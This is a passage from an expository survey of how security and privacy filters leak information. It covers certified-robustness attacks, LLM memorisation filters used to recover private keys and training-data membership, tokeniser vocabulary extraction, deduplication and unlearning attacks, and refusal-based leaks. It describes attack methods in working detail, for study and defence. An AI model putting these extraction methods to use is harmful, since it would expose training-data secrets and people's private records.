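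Cullen and colleagues then attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with MACER, a method intended to enlarge certificates, but the certificates were far smaller than before. At the lowest noise level, the median adversarial example was about 24 times as far from the original image as the certified radius. The attack still found the smallest alteration for 76% of images, although such a short radius can hardly have saved much searching. An attacker without certificates can also shrink an alteration, using a binary search between the misclassified image and the original. Cullen and colleagues didn't test a version of their attack that did this without certificates, so their results don't show how much of its success came from the certificates and how much from the two-stage search.

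Cullen and colleagues also tried a different kind of certificate, from interval bound propagation. This method takes the range of values each input feature could have after a small change and calculates, layer by layer, the range each number inside the network could reach. If the final ranges rule out every other label, the certificate holds. The new attack again did better than PGD. They concluded that the designers of every certification method should consider this risk. However, they tested only one small network for handwritten digits, compared the new attack only with PGD, and did not fully tune either attack.

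### Whether to keep certificates confidential

Cullen and colleagues argue that operators should treat certificates and vote shares as "highly confidential information that must not be released". Anyone who knows σ and the vote shares can calculate the certified radius, so hiding the radius while publishing the shares doesn't protect it from them. With two labels, anyone who knows σ and the radius can also calculate the vote shares. For example, a radius of 0.64 at σ = 0.5 means that 90% of the votes went to the winning label. Hiding σ helps only partly, since the attack still found smaller alterations in some tests even when the attacker's guess at σ was 50% too high.

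The experiments don't show what an attacker gains from someone publishing certificates, however. Cullen and colleagues assume an attacker who can obtain gradients and, for methods other than smoothing, has full access to the model. Someone who holds the model can compute certificates themselves, as the paper's algorithm does at every step. A published list of certificates for ordinary images would be of little use to this attacker, who needs the radius at each new point the attack reaches.

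Publishing certificates could still save attackers computing time, since a full ImageNet certificate took Cohen and colleagues almost two minutes. But the attack took about five seconds per ImageNet image on two newer processors, including computing all the certificates, which suggests that rough estimates suffice. Certificates are also becoming faster to compute. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes fast substitutes for smoothing certificates that accept a controlled rate of false approvals, such as 5%. An attacker could tolerate a much higher rate, because a mistaken jump only adds another step.

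Secrecy matters more against an attacker who can only send queries to a live service. If the service returns a certificate with each answer, the attacker can alter the input slightly, see whether the radius shrinks, and work out which way the boundary lies. Certificates would be unusually good for this purpose because they are based on so many noisy copies of the input. When the true vote share is 90%, an estimate from 100 copies is typically off by three percentage points, while an estimate from the 100,000 copies used for a certificate is off by about a tenth of a point.

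A filter that issued certificates would also weaken the account bans described in the previous section. The filter accepts everything within the certified radius of an accepted input, so an attacker could start from a harmless image, move towards a forbidden one in steps slightly smaller than the current radius, and approach the boundary without a single rejection.

Confidentiality would do the most good in this case, which Cullen and colleagues did not test. The evidence that it would help comes mainly from the experiments on scores, where copying a simple model from verdicts alone took about 50 times as many queries as copying it from scores. That is enough reason to leave certificates off live answers, but not to withhold summary figures, such as the 49% that Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet, because these don't reveal the radius of any particular input.

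Even when an operator returns only labels, an attacker can learn that an input lies near a decision boundary, because a smoothed classifier abstains when the vote is too close. More computation makes abstentions rarer. In one ImageNet test by Cohen and colleagues, the classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, and on 1% when it used 10,000.

A large certified radius is also a poor measure of protection against attackers who rely on queries. Maho et al. (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, found a major mismatch between the settings that produce strong certificates and those that stop such attackers while keeping the classifier accurate. An operator might therefore accept the risks of publishing certificates yet still learn little about the attacks customers face.

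Certified robustness can also protect information. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses it to protect the privacy of the person whose data a classifier processes. If every input within a certain radius gets the same label, an observer who sees only the label can't tell which of those inputs the person supplied. This protection depends on the operator withholding the certificate, because the radius varies even among inputs with the same label and could help an observer tell them apart.

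### Spoofed and false certificates

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which exploits this. The attacker alters an image until it lies far inside the region of a wrong label, rather than just across the nearest boundary. The classifier then gives nearly all noisy copies of the image the same wrong label, so the certified radius is large. In one example, a smoothed classifier confidently labelled a black swan as a hook.

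Such an image lies far from the original in straight-line distance, so the attacker has to make a large change hard to see. The Shadow Attack maximises

L(x + α) − λ₁·C(α) − λ₂·TV(α) − λ₃·D(α)

where α is the alteration, L rewards a wrong label with a strong certificate, and the λs are weights. C penalises large overall shifts in colour, TV penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and D penalises changes that affect red, green and blue differently. The result tends to look like a soft change in lighting. To attack a smoothed classifier, Ghiasi and colleagues averaged L over 400 noisy copies and adjusted the image in 300 steps.

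On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers on spoofed images received larger certificates on average than the right answers on untouched images at all four noise levels. At σ = 0.5, the average radius was 0.65 for the wrong answers and 0.47 for the right ones. On ImageNet, the averages were about equal at σ = 0.25, but at σ = 0.5 the spoofed certificates were smaller, averaging 0.38 against 0.61. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the wrong labels for ImageNet to save computing time, so a fuller search might have found larger spoofed certificates.

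They also attacked CROWN-IBP, a training method based on interval bound propagation. At the larger of two certificate sizes, nine small CIFAR-10 networks gave certified wrong answers on an average of 33% of the altered images, but certified right answers on only 28% of the unaltered ones.

Every certificate in these experiments correctly guarantees that small changes to the altered image won't change its label. An operator who used a minimum radius as an acceptance test would be wrongly treating a large radius as evidence that nobody has tampered with the image. If that operator also showed users the radius, an attacker could see how close each attempt came to passing.

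A later attack, described in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026), needs much smaller alterations. It changes only the parts of a photograph that matter most to the classifier, following the natural outlines of objects. In one example, the original image had a radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack obtained a radius of 1.14 with an alteration of size 13.28, and the new attack obtained 1.23 with an alteration of size 4. Against a group of three smoothed networks at σ = 0.25, the new attack produced a wrong label for nearly all images, compared with about 40% for the Shadow Attack.

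People who compared the two kinds of altered image judged the new kind more natural 58% to 74% of the time, depending on the size of the alteration. Vo and colleagues used 100 ImageNet photographs per setting and gave the attacker full access to the model. Their study therefore confirms that spoofing works on large images, but it does not show what an attacker could achieve through queries alone.

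Other attacks produce false certificates. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler et al., 2025) reports that an existing certifier approved any output in which every label had the same score. Someone with access to the model could search for an input that made all the scores zero, and the certifier would then certify the answer as robust to changes of any size. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes how a tampered random number generator could make smoothing overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The standard statistical tests for randomness didn't detect the tampering.

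The developer may also cheat. Computers round numbers, and *Sound randomized smoothing in floating-point arithmetic* warns that a malicious company could exploit the rounding errors to issue fake certificates for a test set it has already seen. The proposed repair adds almost no overhead for images, but customers can't easily tell whether a company has adopted it. Outsiders can catch errors and fraud of this kind if they can examine the certifier and recompute its results. If the operator keeps the certificates, vote shares and σ secret from everyone, customers have to trust its arithmetic, random numbers and honesty.

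## How filters reveal the data they protect

Some filters compare each input or output with stored data, such as a list of banned websites or a model's training text. If such a filter acts only when it finds a match, anyone who can query it and see whether it acts can test guesses about the stored data, even if the operator keeps that data encrypted. Like the password check described earlier, the filter reveals almost nothing if there are too many candidates to try, but it reveals far more if the attacker can try every candidate or guess a record piece by piece.

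### Cleanfeed

In June 2004 BT, one of the largest British internet providers, began to block web pages containing child abuse images. It took the addresses from a confidential list kept by the Internet Watch Foundation, which runs the UK's hotline for reporting such material. Inspecting every web request would have been expensive, so the system, known as Cleanfeed, worked in two stages. The first stage checked only the numerical address of the server a customer wanted to reach, and diverted the request to a separate machine if that server hosted any page on the list. That machine compared the full web address with the list and returned a "page unavailable" error if it found a match.

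BT reportedly stored the list in an unreadable form, but its filter, Cleanfeed, could still help someone find the illegal sites it was meant to block. Clayton's *Failures in a Hybrid Content Blocking System* (2005) showed that customers could detect which addresses were diverted, because test messages to them got a different kind of reply. He tested 256 neighbouring addresses at a Russian hosting company and found that Cleanfeed diverted 17 of them. A public directory linked nine of the 17 to 91 websites. Clayton didn't visit the sites, since viewing such images is a crime, so he couldn't tell how many were illegal and how many merely shared a server with an illegal site. He calculated that a single dial-up connection could test all 8.3 million Russian addresses in just under a day.

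A few days after Clayton presented the paper, another provider, Brightview, announced that it had fixed the same weakness in its own two-stage filter. After the fix, both the filtering machine and the real website answered test messages, but Clayton could still tell them apart because a reply shows roughly how many network links it has crossed, and the filtering machine was much closer. He concluded that an operator can make the attack harder but can't rule it out, and that the easiest defence is to look for scanning in the logs and disconnect the customer responsible. According to The Register (2006), a spokesman for the Internet Watch Foundation called the research an "academic paper" and stressed how much work an attacker would have to do.

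### Filters against repeating training text

Language models memorise some of their training text and can output it word for word. To prevent this, some developers add a memorisation filter. In their 2023 study of privacy side channels, Debenedetti and colleagues analyse a filter that checks, each time the model writes a token (a word or part of a word), whether the last k tokens appear together anywhere in the training data. If they do, the filter replaces the newest token with the most likely one that doesn't complete a match.

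If a filter blocks every k-token sequence in the training data, any k-token sequence the model outputs must be absent from that data. This gives an attacker perfect non-membership inference, because the attacker never wrongly rules out a text that is in the data. Showing that a text is in the data is harder, because when the model doesn't output it, the filter may have blocked it or the model may have generated other words anyway.

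Debenedetti and colleagues describe two ways to tell these cases apart. In products that let users switch the filter off, the attacker first gives the model the beginning of the text with the filter off and checks that the model continues it correctly. The attacker then repeats the prompt with the filter on, and the text is in the training data if the continuation changes and isn't if it stays the same. When the filter can't be switched off, the attacker repeats the text many times in the prompt and stops just before the end of the last copy. Any capable model will complete such an obvious pattern, so if the model doesn't, the filter almost certainly blocked the output.

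Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), developers could choose to block suggestions of 150 characters or more that matched public code. The researchers took dated additions to tqdm, a popular open-source project, and tested which ones the filter would block. It usually blocked additions made before October 2021, with several exceptions. Copilot could produce every later addition with the filter on. They inferred that GitHub had last collected training data in October 2021, which was also the cutoff for other OpenAI models of the time.

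The experiment directly dates only the code that the filter searched. The main evidence that Copilot's training data had the same date is the agreement with the other models. GitHub now compares suggestions with an index of all public code on its site, which it refreshes every few months, so the same test today would probably date the latest refresh rather than Copilot's training data. Users who allow matches can also see links to the original code. The filter can now leak little because the index contains no private code.

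### Recovering private keys

In the second experiment, Debenedetti and colleagues simulated what could happen if the training data did contain secrets. They used GPT-Neo, a family of openly available language models, and built a filter that blocked every 20-token sequence in its training data. They then added 1,000 private keys, of the kind used to log in to remote computers, to the filter but not to the model's training data. Any key an attacker recovered must therefore have leaked from the filter.

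Every key file opens with the same standard line. The attacker starts from this line, tests each possible next token until the filter blocks one, adds that token to the text and repeats. This is practical because the tests for each token add to the total instead of multiplying it. With 10,000 candidates per token, finding three tokens takes at most 30,000 tests one at a time but up to a trillion together, so guessing a whole key at once would be hopeless. Vaudenay's padding attack was practical for the same reason, because it recovered a message byte by byte.

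Each test was over 99.9% accurate, but with more than 10,000 candidates, several wrong ones can remain at every step. The attacker follows each wrong candidate until reaching a point where the filter blocks no continuation, then backs up. Trying common tokens first saves many queries. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, averaging roughly 340,000 queries per key for the two larger models. That is a large number for one account, but access to a valuable computer would easily justify it.

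Model developers still use filters of this kind, and some announce when the filters act. In *RECITATION just started out the blue*, a post on Google's developer forum, Martin_Phee complained that a Gemini model had begun to stop partway through public documents with the label "RECITATION". Someone replied that the output may resemble text from copyrighted sources in the training data. With a label like this, an attacker would not have to work out why the model had stopped, though the word "may" suggests that the filter also makes mistakes.

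Debenedetti and colleagues found a related leak in the tokeniser, the component that divides text into tokens. Developers usually derive its vocabulary from training data, so it can contain rare strings from that data. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once. An attacker can state a fact, add a long run of padding and then ask about the fact. The model will answer correctly only if the padding uses few enough tokens for the fact to fit within the limit, so the attacker can tell from the answer whether a string in the padding is a single token. The method recovered the entire vocabulary of GPT-2, including several Reddit usernames, but took 820 million queries.

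### Deduplication

Training data collected from the web contains many copies of the same material, and models are much more likely to memorise what they see repeatedly. Developers therefore remove duplicates before training, partly to protect privacy. But whether one record is kept then depends on whether another is present.

If a company's deduplication software deletes every copy of a duplicated image, rather than keeping one, an attacker who has a photograph can test whether it is in the company's training set. The attacker plants a copy with a wrong label, such as a cat labelled as a truck, where the company will collect it. If the original is also in the set, the software will remove both. After training, the attacker shows the model the photograph. If the model has learned the wrong label, it must have trained on the planted copy, so the original was absent. If the model shows no trace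 of the wrong label, the original was probably present.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on models trained on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, with 250 target images. The table compares their attack with an earlier one that also plants mislabelled copies but doesn't exploit deduplication. The last column gives the true positive rate (the share of images in the training set that the attack identified) when the attack wrongly flagged only 0.01% of images outside the training set.

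| Deduplication | Attack | Planted copies per target | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Earlier attack | 1 | 4.0% |
| None | Earlier attack | 8 | 6.3% |
| Deletes all copies | New attack | 1 | 98.0% |
| Keeps one of several identical copies | New attack | 1 | 40.9% |
| Keeps one of several similar copies | New attack | 8 | 90.4% |

If the software keeps one of two identical copies, the planted one survives half the time, which explains the 40.9%. The attacker can do better when the software also removes near-duplicates. Such software typically turns each image into a list of numbers of length 1 and treats two images as duplicates if their cosine similarity, the sum of the products of matching numbers, is at least some threshold α. The attacker wants planted images that resemble the target but not one another. If the target's list is (1, 0, 0, …), suitable lists are

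(α, √(1 − α²), 0, …), (α, 0, √(1 − α²), …), and so on

Each planted image has a similarity of α with the target but only α² with the other planted images. If α is set to the software's default threshold of 0.9, α² is 0.81, which is below the threshold, so the software keeps all the planted images when the target is absent. When the target is present, it links them into one group, and the software keeps only one image. The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold exactly, since images designed for 0.9 work in principle for any threshold above 0.81 and up to 0.9. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that randomising the threshold wouldn't prevent the attack.

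The paper also describes a version for text. An attacker who knows the wording of a medical form plants a set of passages for each possible diagnosis, and only the set with the patient's real diagnosis collapses when the software removes repeated strings.

Defences against planted data can leak in a similar way. In federated learning, several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. One defence, FoolsGold, reduces the influence of participants whose contributions look too alike. An attacker can join with photographs of a particular person and check whether they affect the model. If they have little effect, that suggests someone else is already contributing similar ones. In ten small trials, this method was 85% accurate at identifying whether the target was taking part, compared with 67.5% for a well-informed attacker who didn't exploit the defence.

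All these attacks require the attacker to get data into the training set, and most require a copy of the record in question. Debenedetti and colleagues think developers should still remove duplicates. Without deduplication, a model leaks repeated records to anyone who queries it, and the protection differential privacy gives falls exponentially with the number of copies. They consider these everyday risks "far too egregious" to accept in order to avoid a targeted attack.

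### Why differential privacy didn't prevent the leak

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single record has much influence on what an algorithm releases. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, give the standard definition. A randomised algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and any set O of possible outputs,

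P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ

Here δ is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 1, changing one record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. If ε is 7.5, the factor is about 1,800, which protects very little. To train a model with this guarantee, developers usually limit how far each record can move the model at each step and then add random noise.

A differential privacy guarantee covers the dataset that reaches the training algorithm, which may differ from the data collected. Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-duplicates of one CIFAR-10 image and removed duplicates before training. Adding or removing that one image from the collected data then changed 256 records in the training data. They trained 128 models and used the success of their membership attack to calculate a lower bound on the true ε. For stated values of 1, 1.5 and 3, the true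 values were at least 7.5, 17 and 22. The proof and the code were correct, but the guarantee for a group of k records is only k times ε. The stated ε therefore held for the filtered dataset but not for the collected data, which is what matters to people outside the company.

A memorisation filter is worse still. It consults the original text directly, so no amount of noise during training limits what it reveals.

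Hu and colleagues have since calculated how much deduplication can weaken privacy. For one common way of adding noise, and under simplifying assumptions, their bound on privacy loss rises from ε to ε(1 + p), where p is twice the size of the largest cluster of near-duplicates. They describe the increase as minimal for typical datasets, but a largest cluster of only five images would raise the bound from 1 to 11. The bound also gives no useful protection when many records that differ from one another all resemble one further record, and they note that the 2023 attack used a similar arrangement. They regard such datasets as pathological and of little practical interest, but an attacker who can plant data may create one deliberately. They propose testing whether a dataset is close to a dangerous case and refusing to train if it is, with noise added to the test so that the refusal doesn't leak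 information either. They worked this out in detail for a different processing step and expect it to carry over to deduplication.

### Other users' queries

A filter can also expose a system's users. Attackers searching for a classifier's weak points usually send many similar queries, so some defences store a fingerprint of each query and reject new ones that closely resemble an old one. If the defence keeps a separate record for each account, an attacker can evade it by spreading the queries over several accounts. One such defence, Blacklight, therefore compares each query with those of all users.

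A filter that stores past queries and rejects repeats lets anyone check whether somebody else has submitted a particular image. Debenedetti and colleagues sent 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to a system with such a filter, to stand in for ordinary users' queries. They then submitted those images again, along with 1,000 others. The system rejected every image from the first group and none from the second, so the attack was right every time. No attack on the model alone could have revealed this, since the model doesn't store its queries.

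The attacker must already have the image or something very close to it, and the test works only once, because the attacker's own query then enters the record. The test could still do harm if, for example, an employer used it to find out whether anyone had submitted a leaked document. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the system could wait for a random number of similar queries before it rejects one, but they didn't test this. They also point out that a tool that detects AI-written text by searching a log of a model's past outputs would have the same weakness, which its designers had acknowledged.

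### Private data used only for selection

Since 2023, researchers have found similar leaks in how developers choose training data. A hospital with a few hundred private scans might use them to pick the most relevant images from a huge public collection, then train a model only on those images. The method looks safe because the model isn't trained on the private scans.

*Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on each stage of this process. One common method gives every public image a score equal to its similarity to the closest private image. An attacker with a list of candidate private images can calculate these similarities too. A candidate can't be in the private set if its similarity to any public image exceeds that image's score, and it almost certainly is in the set if its similarity exactly equals the score. In one test, such scores let the attacker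 identify 98.4% of the private images at a false positive rate of 1%.

The selected public images also leak information, even without scores, but only about private images that influenced the selection. This limit happens to protect many records. In one medical collection, 98% of the images weren't the closest match for any public image. Removing the most exposed private images exposed others in their place.

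To attack a finished model, Wahdany and colleagues planted public images with unrelated captions, each designed to be selected only if a certain private image was present. A model trained on a selected image learns the odd pairing, which the attacker can look for. In a private set of 100 satellite photographs, this identified up to 21.4% of the images at a 1% false positive rate. That figure assumes an attacker would detect every trace, because it is based on which planted images were selected. The researchers trained models only to confirm that planted images leave a trace.

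Differential privacy works here if the developer applies it to the selection itself. Adding noise to the similarities cut the 98.4% to 5.4% at ε = 100 and to 1.1% at ε = 10, about what guessing would achieve. Wahdany and colleagues left open how much this reduces the model's quality. *CoLA* (2026) examines a related case, in which a developer trains on only part of a private dataset. An attacker who knows the general selection rule tries to infer which records the developer included and which it left out.

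### Removal requests

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to delete their data. Machine unlearning is meant to remove a record's influence from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. An attacker who can compare the model before and after unlearning can learn about the deleted record from the difference. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports nearly perfect reconstructions of deleted records from linear regression models. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) extends the idea to neural networks and recovers what a deleted image looked like, but assumes the attacker has full access to both versions of the model.

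Deleting one person's data can also expose people who never asked for deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published median. If five people report salaries of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, the median is 40. If the person who earns 60 withdraws and the median of an even-sized group is taken as the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 30, which is somebody else's salary.

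They then show how deletion requests can make a harmless statistic reveal what other people contributed. Suppose a company counts how often each number occurs in its dataset, then publishes how many of those totals leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. An attacker has contributed 300 copies of every number, and everyone else combined has contributed at most one copy of each. Every number then occurs 300 or 301 times, so the published count is zero. The attacker deletes two copies of the number 7, leaving 299 if someone else contributed a 7 and 298 otherwise. Only 299 leaves a remainder of 2, so the published count becomes 1 in the first case and stays at zero in the second. Deleting a third copy ensures the count is zero again, so the attacker can test another number.

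Adding a little noise to each published count doesn't stop this, because the attacker can ask about many numbers at once and combine the answers. In a more elaborate version, an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset. The attack works even if the company retrains perfectly after every deletion, which most definitions of unlearning treat as the ideal. Cohen and colleagues propose a different standard: deletions must reveal nothing about the remaining records beyond what the original release and the deleted values already disclosed. They say that some existing unlearning methods already meet this standard. Their examples of the attack are mathematical constructions.

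*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used 25,000 prompts to extract email addresses from a language model, removed every extracted address from the training data, and retrained the model. The new model revealed addresses that the old one had not. The same prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of removal.

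A company can block a person's name with a filter instead of changing the model. *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* (Magnussen and Böhme, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Bing Copilot falsely presented a German court reporter as a criminal, and how a filter then stopped it from using his name. Magnussen and Böhme call such filters a quick fix that can make it harder for readers to find a journalist's real work.

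A name filter also lets the public test who is on its list. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation with an error whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media reported that the names of two law professors had the same effect, and users soon found more by trial and error. OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer", but according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, several other names still triggered the error and the company gave no explanation. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how the company reviews people's requests to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers, but not how it enforces the requests it grants. If it does this by blocking names, anyone who triggers the error can infer that the person named may have wanted something removed. They can't tell from the error whether that person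 made a request, threatened to sue or was blocked by mistake.

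## What refusals and silence reveal

ChatGPT's error for "David Mayer" was informative only because most other names didn't trigger it. More generally, if a system refuses only in some cases, and those cases depend on a secret, each refusal reveals part of the secret. Database researchers studied this problem long before chatbots existed, because companies and statistical agencies wanted to answer questions about groups while hiding each person's record.

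### Three salaries

Suppose a company's database answers questions about groups of salaries but must never reveal an individual's. A questioner already knows that the largest of three salaries is 5, and now asks for the larger of the first two. If the true answer is 5, the system can give it safely, because the third salary could be anything up to 5. If the true answer is 4, giving it would show that the third salary is 5, so the system refuses. But a questioner who knows how the system decides can work out that it refuses only when the third salary is 5, so the refusal reveals that salary too.

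An attacker can exploit this on a large scale. Given 1,000 salaries, all different, the attacker divides them into groups of four and asks for the largest salary in each group. The attacker then leaves one person out and asks for the largest of the other three. One time in four, the person left out is the top earner and the system refuses. Otherwise the attacker leaves out a second person, and the system refuses one time in three. The chance of exposing a salary in each group is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, so the attacker can expect to learn 125 exact salaries, even though the system never gives an answer that would expose anyone.

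Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013), in *Denials leak information*, the journal version of their 2005 paper *Simulatable Auditing*, propose that the system should decide whether to refuse using only what the questioner already knows: the earlier questions and answers, and the new question. The system refuses if any set of salaries that fits the earlier answers would make a truthful reply dangerous. In the example, salaries of 3, 4 and 5 would, so the system refuses even if the real salaries are 5, 4 and 3 and the true answer would be harmless.

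The method is called simulatable auditing because the questioner could simulate the decision themselves. A decision they can predict with certainty has only one possible value, so by the bit count used earlier it reveals log₂(1) = 0 bits.

The rule makes the system refuse some questions it could have answered safely. If each of the three people is equally likely to be the sole top earner, the answer would have been harmless two times in three. For totals, the rule causes no unnecessary refusals. Anyone who knows the total for three people and the total for two of them can find the third salary by subtraction, whatever the numbers are. If salaries can take any value, a system can therefore judge questions about totals just by looking at which people each one covers.

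If "exposed" means that the questioner learns an exact salary, the rule allows a system to give an answer that narrows someone's salary to between 4.9 and 5. The system also can't account for what the questioner has heard from colleagues, or for answers that two questioners have pooled.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014) proposes instead that the system work out what each refusal has leaked and account for this when judging later questions. This could avoid some unnecessary refusals. But in the salary example the first refusal already reveals everything, so the system would have to consider what a refusal would leak before making it.

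### Refusing every time, or lying

Controlled query evaluation is a related field that deals with secrets of any kind. The system logs what it has told each user and checks whether a new answer, combined with the log and the user's background knowledge, would imply a secret. If so, the system can refuse, lie, or do some of each. *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2002) brought these main options into one framework. The right choice depends partly on whether users know which facts are secret.

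Suppose a hospital must not let outsiders learn that a certain patient has a certain illness. They may learn that she doesn't have it.

| Rule | Reply if she has the illness | Reply if she doesn't | What someone who knows the rule learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse only when the truth is secret | Refusal | "No" | Whether she has it |
| Refuse whatever the truth is | Refusal | Refusal | Nothing |
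| Lie when the truth is secret | "No" | "No" | Nothing |

Uniform refusal follows the same principle as simulatable auditing. The hospital can never confirm that a patient is healthy, but it misleads nobody. Under the lying rule, someone who knows the rule learns nothing from "no", but someone who doesn't may act on a false answer, which could be dangerous if that person is a paramedic.

Lies also tend to require further lies. Suppose a questioner already knows that the patient has one of two illnesses, both secret, and asks about the first. "Yes" exposes that illness and "no" exposes the other. A system whose only defence is lying must keep users from learning that she has one or the other, for instance by lying about which ward she is in. Lying fails completely if the hospital must hide both possible answers to a question and users know it, because the system would then lie every time and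 users could reverse its answer.

A combined method lies when only the true answer would expose a secret, and refuses when "yes" and "no" would both expose one. The system can check the second condition without knowing the true answer, so the refusal reveals nothing. The combination can be more helpful than lying or refusing alone. When users don't know what the secrets are, refusal can protect the same secrets as lying while giving more useful answers.

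All these methods require the system to work out everything a user could infer, which is feasible only if the facts and rules are in a formal language. *Controlled Query Evaluation in DL-Lite through Epistemic Protection Policies (Extended Abstract)*, by Cima, Lembo and colleagues, presents a new language for writing protection policies. Nobody has a comparable way to list what a reader could infer from ordinary prose.

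### Neither confirm nor deny

Governments also use uniform refusals. In March 1975, news organisations reported that the Hughes Glomar Explorer, officially a privately owned research ship, really belonged to the US government. The CIA was using it to try to salvage a sunken Soviet submarine. Further stories described the agency's efforts to persuade the media not to publish, and a journalist, Harriet Phillippi, requested the records of those contacts under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the Office of Government Information Services (2024), the US government's freedom-of-information ombudsman, the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any, but added that "if such information were to exist, the subject matter would be classified". Confirming that the records existed would have officially acknowledged the project, which the press reports had not done. Lawyers now call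 this kind of reply a Glomar response.

Phillippi sued. In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court, compared her position to that of someone who has asked for a document that reads either "yes, we have such records" or "no, we don't". The court ruled against the CIA, holding that it must first explain in public, in as much detail as possible, why it could neither confirm nor deny having the records, and that Phillippi must be able to challenge the explanation. Only then should a judge consider secret evidence, if necessary. This was a narrower question than whether the CIA could refuse, though ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA* (2023), a civil liberties group's summary of a later case, cites the ruling as one that allowed it to. Judge MacKinnon dissented, arguing that a statute already exempted the CIA and that the majority was requiring it to disclose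 secrets in order to protect them.

By then the government had undermined its refusal by revealing in a Los Angeles tax case that it owned the ship. After the case went back to the lower court, the Carter administration abandoned the refusal and acknowledged the CIA's role in May 1977, according to a 1981 ruling in the same dispute, *Phillippi v. CIA*.

A Glomar response protects a secret only if the agency also uses it when it has nothing to hide. Imagine that a journalist asks about ten ships. If the agency replies "no records" for nine and "we can neither confirm nor deny" for the tenth, the journalist knows which ship to investigate. More generally, let p be the probability, before any reply, that the agency has records. Suppose it always gives a Glomar response when it has them, and does so in a fraction g of cases when it has none. After a Glomar response, the probability that records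 exist is

p / (p + (1 − p)g)

If p is 1% and g is zero, the response raises the probability that the agency has records to 100%. If the agency also gives the response in a tenth of the cases where it has no records, the probability rises to about 9%. If it does so in half of those cases, the probability rises to about 2%. The probability stays at 1% only when g is 1, which means the agency never tells anyone that it has no records. An agency can still tell some requesters this if it restricts the practice to certain topics, but it must define those topics by the wording of a request and not by what is in its files.

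An agency also loses the protection if it has disclosed the secret itself. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013), a notice from a privacy group, describes two cases with opposite outcomes. The CIA could not give a Glomar response about drone strikes because it had already acknowledged having documents. The National Security Agency could give EPIC a Glomar response, despite widespread news reports on the subject, because it had acknowledged nothing. The legal test is therefore what the agency has officially said, even when the public is almost certain of the truth.

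### An assistant that can read patient records

Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to answer messages from the public, and someone asks what is in Maria Lopez's record. The assistant replies that it can't share her record because patient information is confidential. When the same person asks about an invented name, the assistant replies that it can't find a patient by that name. The difference between the replies confirms that Lopez is a patient, even though the assistant withheld her record. If the clinic treats addiction, that may be the most sensitive fact in the record.

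The remedy is for the assistant to give the same reply for every name, such as "I can't say whether any particular person is a patient here", and to choose that reply before looking anything up. If it searches first, a real patient's name might produce a slower reply, and a language model that has read the record might word its refusal differently. The safest design checks who is asking and retrieves records only for people entitled to see them. The assistant then can't leak Lopez's record to a stranger, because it never receives the record when a stranger asks. These measures also withhold information from people with a good reason to ask, such as a brother trying to find out where an ambulance has taken his sister.

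### Permitted answers that add up

A system can reveal a secret through the questions it answers, even if it refuses every forbidden question and its refusals reveal nothing. For example, a personnel assistant might refuse to disclose Bob's salary but disclose his team's total salary and, with his teammates' consent, each of their salaries.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, argue that developers should measure what a user can infer from a language model's answers, rather than judging only whether each answer is acceptable. They define impermissible information leakage as

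p₁ log(p₁ / p₀)

where p₀ is the probability that the user assigns to the correct answer to a forbidden question before talking to the model, and p₁ is the probability afterwards. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. If Bob's salary could equally well be in any of eight grades and the permitted answers settle which one, the leakage is 1 × log₂(8) = 3 bits.

The factor p₁ at the front makes the measure depend on how sure the user ends up. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 leaves the user nearly certain, and the formula gives about 2.9 bits. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but it leaves the user still almost ignorant, and the formula gives about 0.03 bits.

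Glukhov and colleagues judge a whole system by its average leakage over all the replies it might give, counting only changes in belief about forbidden answers. A system meets their standard if this expected leakage is at most ε for every series of k questions and every attacker in a stated class. The standard resembles differential privacy, and they see a repeat of an earlier failure, when removing names from datasets did not protect people because others could identify them by combining the remaining details.

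One system that meets the standard for a single question decides at random whether to reply. It gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty message, where

t = ε / L

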